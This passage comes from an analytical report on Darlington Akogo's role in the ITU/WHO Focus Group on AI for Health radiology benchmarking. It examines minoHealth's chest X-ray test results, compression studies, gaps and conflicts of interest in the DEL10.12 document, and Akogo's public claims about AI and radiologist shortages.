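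### The larger Ghanaian test

Akogo and colleagues then ran the models on 561 X-rays from Euracare, of which 87 showed cardiomegaly, 21 showed pleural effusion and 465 were healthy. These counts add up to 573, so 12 patients presumably had both conditions. The models scored 0.91 and 0.98 for cardiomegaly, and 0.97 and 0.92 for pleural effusion.

These figures are much more precise than the country scores in the smaller test, with margins of roughly ±0.02 to ±0.04 for cardiomegaly and ±0.05 to ±0.08 for pleural effusion. They are fairly good evidence that the models could tell ill patients from healthy ones at Euracare, provided the models had not trained on the same patients.

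It does not show that they beat radiologists, because no radiologists read these images. It also does not show that they work elsewhere in Ghana, because Euracare is a single private centre that the paper calls "top-tier", and a public hospital may have older machines and sicker patients.

The researchers repeated the test with only 150 of the healthy images and got almost the same scores, between 0.90 and 0.97. This adds little, because the AUC does not depend on the proportion of healthy patients, so removing some of them at random should barely change it.

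### Image compression

The Universidade de Brasília researchers studied X-ray compression, which hospitals with slow internet connections may need before sending images to an AI system. They used COVID-Next, which was 94.76% accurate on uncompressed images. Their experiments began before the audit trial, so this figure almost certainly does not come from the 917 Indian cases.

The researchers compressed the test images with JPEG and JPEG 2000, two common formats that discard some detail, and measured the accuracy at different file sizes. In some runs they first shrank the images to 256 × 256 pixels. Moderate compression made the files much smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped noticeably once the compression ratio fell below about 0.10. The text of DEL10.12 contradicts the graph's caption about which coloured curve represents which method, so it is hard to tell which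 method did best.

A second experiment, on a system that detects brain tumours, also found compression settings that saved a lot of data without harming accuracy. But the two systems reacted differently to compression, and the researchers warned against applying their results to other cases. Everyone taking part in a benchmark should therefore use the same image format. Otherwise, a system could get a lower score because of the files it received.

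Dominick Romano of Drainpipe.io, an American company, contributed a test of a compression method that is supposed to preserve every detail. The method reduced a chest CT file from 134.2 MB to 16.8 MB in 0.66 seconds, while the standard tool GZIP took 3.8 seconds to reduce it to 100.7 MB. But the test used only one file, and Romano's method split the work across 256 parallel threads. The test did not involve AI diagnosis.

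### Blank sections and conflicts of interest

The results section of DEL10.12 contains only a leftover template instruction, "Insert here the reports of the different benchmarking runs." The discussion section is a list of suggested topics, including "field implementation success stories". Where the document should explain how to label the test data, control their quality and decide how many cases a fair test needs, it also has only prompts. The Focus Group approved the document without these details, which are some of the most important in a benchmark.

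The minoHealth study appears under the heading "Audit trial", like the COVID-19 exercise, but it was less independent than the heading suggests. Akogo contributed it himself, according to the progress notes in ITU's March 2023 draft. In the Focus Group's plan, an audit meant a mixed team of experts would examine a developer's model. In this study, the developer collected most of the images, ran the test and wrote up the results with radiologists from Ghanaian hospitals and universities.

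Akogo had a conflict of interest. The document he edited includes a study of his own company's products that concludes they would be "of great utility" in sub-Saharan Africa. The annex on conflicts of interest reads, in full, "No declarations made by the contributors to this document." This does not mean the contributors declared that they had no conflicts, and it is unclear whether anyone asked them.

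The opening pages give Akogo's affiliation and the study's title names minoHealth, so readers could see the connection. Company studies are common in this field, and a conflict of interest does not make the numbers wrong. But a declaration would have been easy to add, and the missing details about labels and training data matter more when the people who chose the labels and data stood to benefit from a good result.

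According to ITU's March 2023 minutes, minoHealth submitted the paper in 2022 to Kaleidoscope, ITU's academic conference, where outside review could have helped check the results. The minutes do not record whether the organizers accepted it. It would be more convincing if an independent group tested the models on images from hospitals that had never shared data with minoHealth. The company's later systems, such as Moremi AI, would need their own tests, because the 2022 scores apply only to the two models in the study.

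## What Akogo argued in public

In January 2020, Akogo told the Ghana News Agency that Africa was "usually late to the table" in adopting new technologies and had no part in deciding how to govern them. He urged African health organisations to join his new topic group, where they could help make the rules for medical AI. Ghana Business News reported the interview in *Ghanaian AI framework gains acceptance into UNITU, WHO standardisation*.

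He repeats this argument in his other talks and interviews, where he also argues that judging a system requires local data and that AI can relieve the shortage of radiologists.

### Talks and interviews

Earlier that month, on 8–9 January, Akogo presented precision evaluation at a Focus Group workshop in Berlin. The audience included researchers, consultants and people from software and drug companies. His written proposal was for radiology, but in Berlin he called the framework "domain-agnostic" and offered the group an open-source prototype. According to the notes in ITU's *Summary* (2020), a participant who had worked on a similar platform had been unable to solve several problems, including how to keep the test data private and who would label them. The notes also include a comment that any collection of data would be skewed.

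In the same session, Sharada Mohanty of the Swiss company AIcrowd presented a working platform that ran developers' code without network access, which would have kept the test images secret. The platform lacked the main feature of Akogo's design, a dashboard for comparing subgroups. The session's summary listed age, gender and location as categories for evaluation, which fits Akogo's proposal, but he was not the only source of the idea. Kerstin Ritter of the Charité hospital in Berlin had also recommended checking accuracy by age, gender and ethnicity in a talk.

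Ghana Business News reported that Akogo would lead a session on radiology in Brasilia later in January. ITU's programme for the public workshop there on 21 January does not list him as a speaker or moderator, though he asked a question from the floor. The session was probably his presentation to the Focus Group's own meeting, which began the next day. There he compared Ghana's 34 radiologists with Kenya's 200. According to ITU's minutes, he argued that AI could reduce radiologists' fatigue, pick out urgent patients and help less experienced radiologists improve.

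In April 2022 he spoke at the World AI Cannes Festival, a trade show, on a health care panel with a surgeon and people from the drug companies Merck, Servier and Janssen. In an interview afterwards, *Entretien avec Darlington Akogo, l'expert en IA* (Kanterian, 2022), he said that AI could create abundance or worsen inequality. He said the world therefore needed "more robust global AI standards, regulations and ethics", but did not specify what they should require.

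On 6 December 2022, Akogo moderated the radiology session at a Focus Group workshop in Douala, Cameroon. ITU's programme lists his talk as "Opportunities in AI for Radiology". Judy Wawira Gichoya spoke on the challenges facing AI in radiology, and Benjamin Sarkodie on those facing radiology in Africa. The programme links to Sarkodie's slides but not to Akogo's, so it gives the subject of Akogo's talk but not his argument.

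ITU also published a biography of him for its Kaleidoscope 2022 conference, but it does not mention a talk. No readily available programme or recording names him as a speaker at ITU's AI for Good summits or webinars, although he may have appeared at one.

Most of his later appearances were at African business and technology events. Citi Newsroom reported that he called for partnerships with development agencies and ethical standards for AI at a business forum in Accra on 7 June 2024. DS-I Africa's *Mr Darlington Akogo* (2025) lists him as a speaker at a health data meeting in Accra in August 2025, and Graphic Online's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to headline Pan African AI summit* lists him as a featured speaker at a 2026 event there.

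### Whether local data are necessary

In Berlin, Akogo gave the example of testing an AI against German doctors on German patients, not American ones. A participant asked why anyone would want a system that worked less well in India than in the United States. The notes record a reply, presumably Akogo's, that the aim was to find the best system for a particular setting, not the best one globally. Both points are reasonable, since a developer should try to fix the gap, but an Indian hospital choosing a system today needs to know how well each one works in India.

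In Brasilia he asked Mauricio Farez, head of the Argentine imaging company Entelai, how much adaptation AI needed for Latin America. Farez answered that gender was the main factor affecting the models' precision and that demographics did not seem to matter for X-rays, according to ITU's *Summary notes* (2020). His answer is weak evidence against Akogo, because he gave no figures and declined to disclose details of Entelai's systems. The hospital studies in Akogo's 2019 paper are better evidence that local testing matters.

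Akogo's public claims about his own products do not always meet the standard he proposed. In his 2023 MyJoyOnline article, *Accra provides lessons on how to run an AI start up*, he described minoHealth's test on images from Ghana, Vietnam and the United States and concluded that "AI outperformed the radiologists." He left out the models' lower scores on the Vietnamese images, which precision evaluation is meant to reveal. He also did not mention that the radiologists' combined answers beat one of the models on cardiomegaly.

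According to the article, the company's platform had users in more than 20 countries. The test covered three countries and two conditions, while the platform covers 14 chest conditions. By Akogo's own argument, a good score in Accra does not show that the system works in a country where nobody has tested it.

Others have repeated the result with even less detail. *AI and digital health for childhood cancer care in Ghana*, a 2025 journal article, refers to "clinical evaluations" in which minoHealth's models outperform radiologists, without mentioning that only four radiologists took part.

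### Whether Africans should help write the standards

One reason to include African organisations is fairness, since the results will affect their patients. Another is that they know things an outsider might miss, such as which machines hospitals use and who reads the X-rays when no radiologist is available. Akogo asserted in the interview, without giving evidence, that Africa is late to adopt AI, but neither reason depends on that claim.

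The evidence is better for his complaint that Africans had little say. The Brasilia minutes list the editors of the Focus Group's planned documents. Four of the 19 topic documents had editors from African organisations: Akogo's and those on heart disease, malaria and falsified medicine. None of the 22 general documents, on matters like ethics, regulation and testing methods, did. Some of the WHO staff listed may have been African, but African institutions clearly had a much smaller role in the rules that applied to every topic.

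Anyone could join the focus group for free, so time and money were probably bigger obstacles than formal exclusion. Hafsa Mwita of the University of Zanzibar gave up co-leading the maternal and child health group because of other work. The Swiss foundation Fondation Botnar helped sixteen participants from low- and middle-income countries travel to Brasilia, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *ITU/WHO Focus Group on “AI for Health” held its eighth workshop* (2020).

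Akogo's appeal seems to have had limited success in his own group. Of the twelve contributors from outside minoHealth to DEL10.12, at least ten worked at institutions in the Americas or Britain.

### Whether AI can relieve the shortage of radiologists

Ghana does have a shortage of radiologists, although the figures vary. According to a profile of Akogo in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the country has 93 certified radiologists for 32 million people, or one for every 800,000. Those numbers actually work out to one for every 344,000. The magazine's ratio would mean 40 radiologists, close to Akogo's older figure of 34, so the magazine may have mixed two sources. Akogo told the magazine that he became interested in the problem in 2012, when he spent a whole day at an Accra hospital trying to see a specialist.

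There is less evidence that AI would help. Akogo's call for participants cites studies in which AI matched or beat radiologists, but these measure accuracy, not how many more patients get a diagnosis. Akogo and colleagues also cite a study of knee injuries in which readers agreed with one another more often with AI assistance. Greater agreement can be useful, but it does not save time by itself, and readers can agree on a wrong answer.

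How much work AI saves depends on how far hospitals trust it. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show disease, and its AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system flags 90 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. If radiologists read only those 180 images, their workload falls by 82%, but they miss the 10 ill patients the AI cleared. If they still read all 1,000, they can see urgent patients sooner, but their workload doesn't fall.

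In his call for participants, Akogo presents AI as support for radiologists, while he told Kanterian that minoHealth's platform "automates the diagnosis" of several conditions. Automation could relieve the shortage much more than support would, but it requires much stronger evidence of safety.

The case for AI is stronger where there is no radiologist. According to the Berlin session's summary, developing countries might benefit from systems that could not beat the best radiologists. A mediocre system may be better than no reading, but it could be worse if false alarms lead to unnecessary treatment. Finding out requires comparing patients' outcomes with and without the AI. Vasantha Kumar Venugopal, who later supplied the images for the COVID-19 audit trial, told the same session that the field had not reached that stage.

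The Stanford profile gives a price of $2 per scan and a turnaround time of under a minute. That price and speed would make AI more accessible, but they don't show that patients get better care.

### After the move to multimodal models

In his 2023 article, Akogo wrote that minoHealth was building a multimodal large language model, with support from a Gates Foundation programme. Such a model can handle both text and images. The Stanford profile describes a version that also takes audio, so users can ask medical questions aloud. The company planned to expand into prescriptions and treatment. CGTN's *Faces of Africa—Darlington Akogo* (2026) describes the company's Moremi system as producing "accurate" diagnoses and treatment plans in more than 50 countries, but gives no test results.

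Akogo's 2019 platform could not test most of this, because it covers only classification. A treatment plan may have several acceptable versions, and a wrong dose can matter more than clumsy wording. Doctors would have to grade the answers for accuracy, omissions and potential harm. They could still report the results by place, gender and age, which is the main idea of precision evaluation.

Akogo's later public statements are more general, though there is no sign that he has abandoned that idea. The 2024 report from Accra mentions ethical standards, and the show notes for *AI in African Healthcare*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast Unlocking Africa, mention trust and "ethical responsibility". Neither describes a way to test a model that gives medical advice, but both are short summaries, so he may have gone into more detail.

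Akogo's ambitions grew. In 2022 he told Kanterian that human general intelligence "far supersedes" the abilities of AI, and set a three-year target of 100 million "AI powered solutions". By the time of the Stanford profile, the company hoped to build artificial general intelligence tools within five years, and he was aiming for more than a billion diagnoses.

### How others have described his role

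The 2020 headline about "acceptance" into UN standardisation exaggerates what happened. Ghana Business News reported that minoHealth's platform had been through an assessment with a technical committee in Berlin and was now part of the workshop's "output document and deliverables". ITU's notes on Akogo's session record his talk and the objections to it in the same format as the other talks, with no mention of an assessment or a decision to adopt the platform. The Focus Group did accept his proposal, in Brasilia, as the basis for a topic group.

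According to ITU's biography, Akogo "leads the development of global regulations and standards for AI in radiology". Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference organizer, used almost the same text on a speaker page. Akogo led the radiology group, but its document is non-binding, and a separate working group, chaired by Naomi Lee of the medical journal *The Lancet* at the time of the Brasilia meeting, handled regulation. Akogo's 2023 article more accurately describes minoHealth as contributing to global standards and regulation. He also contributed outside radiology, and ITU (2023) lists him among the external experts for the Focus Group's document on clinical evaluation.

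### Should a developer lead a standards group?

Developers know how their systems fail and often have access to data. Akogo, for example, could offer images from Ghana. Developers also have a reason to do unpaid work that others may not want to do. At the Brasilia workshop, several topic groups had nothing new to report, and the chair, Thomas Wiegand, said that the Focus Group needed more leaders.

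The symptom assessment group shows that a developer can lead a topic group well. Its driver, Henry Hoffmann, worked for Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker. The Brasilia minutes record the group's "excellent progress" and link to a working demo on a server belonging to Babylon, a competitor. Rivals within a group can object if the leader designs a test to suit one company. The radiology group initially lacked this protection because its first members all came from minoHealth or a partner of the company.

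The main risk is that the leader influences the choice of conditions, images and metrics, and can favour their own product without meaning to. For example, a developer whose system ranks patients well but has a badly chosen cut-off would benefit from a test that reports only the AUC. A company can also benefit from mentioning its UN role to customers and investors, whether or not its product has passed a test.

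The Focus Group was open to people with commercial interests. In its call for participants, ITU invited people "with a vested interest in shaping the benchmarking process". The Brasilia minutes record a request for topic drivers to collect declarations about intellectual property, but a company can profit from a favourable test without owning a patent on it. DEL10.12 contains no declarations of conflicts of interest.

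Excluding developers would have removed the radiology group's most active member. A better solution would be to let developers propose tests and help write the document, while people with no stake in the products choose the final metrics, keep the test images and run the evaluation. Akogo could then have led the discussion without control over how minoHealth's own models scored.
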